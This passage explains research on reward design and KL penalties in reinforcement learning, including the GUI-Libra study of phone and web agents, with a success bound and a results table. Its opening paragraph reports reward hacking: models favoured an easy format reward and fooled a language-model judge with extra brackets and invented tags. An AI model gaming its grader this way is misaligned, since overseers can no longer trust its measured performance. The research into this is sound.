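Ackermann and colleagues gave models one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. Without regularization, the smaller model focused on the format, which was easier to get right, and its accuracy suffered. Results were worse when a language model judged the answers instead of a rule, even though the judge could see the correct answer. The models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model solved 37.5 percent of the test problems before training.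 After training with the judge, it solved 1.9 percent without a KL penalty and 55.5 percent with one. The penalty had made little difference to this model when a rule checked the answers, so the penalty's value depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, trained agents to operate phones and websites from screenshots. For each recorded screen, the agent earned most of its reward by matching the recorded action. The researchers call this reward partially verifiable because a matching action is valid, but a different action may be valid too. For example, if a person opened a shop's search page through the menu, an agent that tapped the search icon would miss that reward despite making an equally good choice.

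They also prove a lower limit on how often the agent completes a whole task:

success ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps, M is the agent's average match rate on recorded screens, and η is the probability that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one. C is at least 1 and grows if the agent reaches some screens more often than the data do. The bound assumes that the agent never reaches a screen outside the data. In a ten-step task with C = 1, two agents can both have a match rate of 90 percent, but the one with η = 8 percent is guaranteed a success rate of at least 80 percent, while the one with η = 2 percent is guaranteed only 20 percent.

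In the experiments, the training reward rose about equally with and without a KL penalty toward the SFT model. But without the penalty, performance on both recorded test screens and live phone tasks declined as training continued. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show how often the model matched the corrected recordings of phone use when given only the overall goal.

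| KL coefficient | Live phone tasks completed | Recorded phone steps, one attempt | Recorded phone steps, best of four attempts | Recorded web steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.0% | 44.5% | 64.6% | 32.0% |
| 0 | 21.7% | 49.8% | 58.0% | 43.8% |
| 0.001 | 25.2% | 55.8% | 65.8% | 42.7% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% | 51.5% | 64.8% | 43.4% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 49.8% | 66.1% | 41.4% |

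The run without a penalty still finished well above the SFT model on live tasks, so training helped despite the imperfect reward. But its best-of-four score on recorded phone steps fell below the SFT model's, which suggests it had lost some alternative actions. The variety of its outputs also dropped sharply during training. A small penalty prevented this loss, but a large one lowered success on live tasks again.

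The live test has just over 100 tasks, so the lead of 25.2 over 21.7 percent amounts to about four tasks. On the recorded web steps, the run without a penalty scored highest with one attempt. How performance changed during training is stronger evidence than any single final score. Across saved versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the correlation between recorded and live performance was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one. The penalty would therefore give a developer who can't run live tests a better idea of which version to choose.

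The theory explains only part of this result. Yang and colleagues show that a KL limit keeps the agent near familiar screens and restricts how much probability it can move from the recorded action to other valid ones. But the unpenalized agents seem to have failed by becoming too narrow, which is closer to the loss of variety that AlphaStar's developers wanted to prevent.

When few of the agent's sampled actions match the recording, a mismatch is weaker evidence of a mistake, so the researchers also shrank the updates that discourage mismatched actions in these cases. With the KL penalty still in place, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on live phone tasks from 39.1 to 42.6 percent and on a set of web tasks from 22.2 to 24.4 percent. The method is sensitive to its settings, and the gain on the phone tasks is again only about four tasks.
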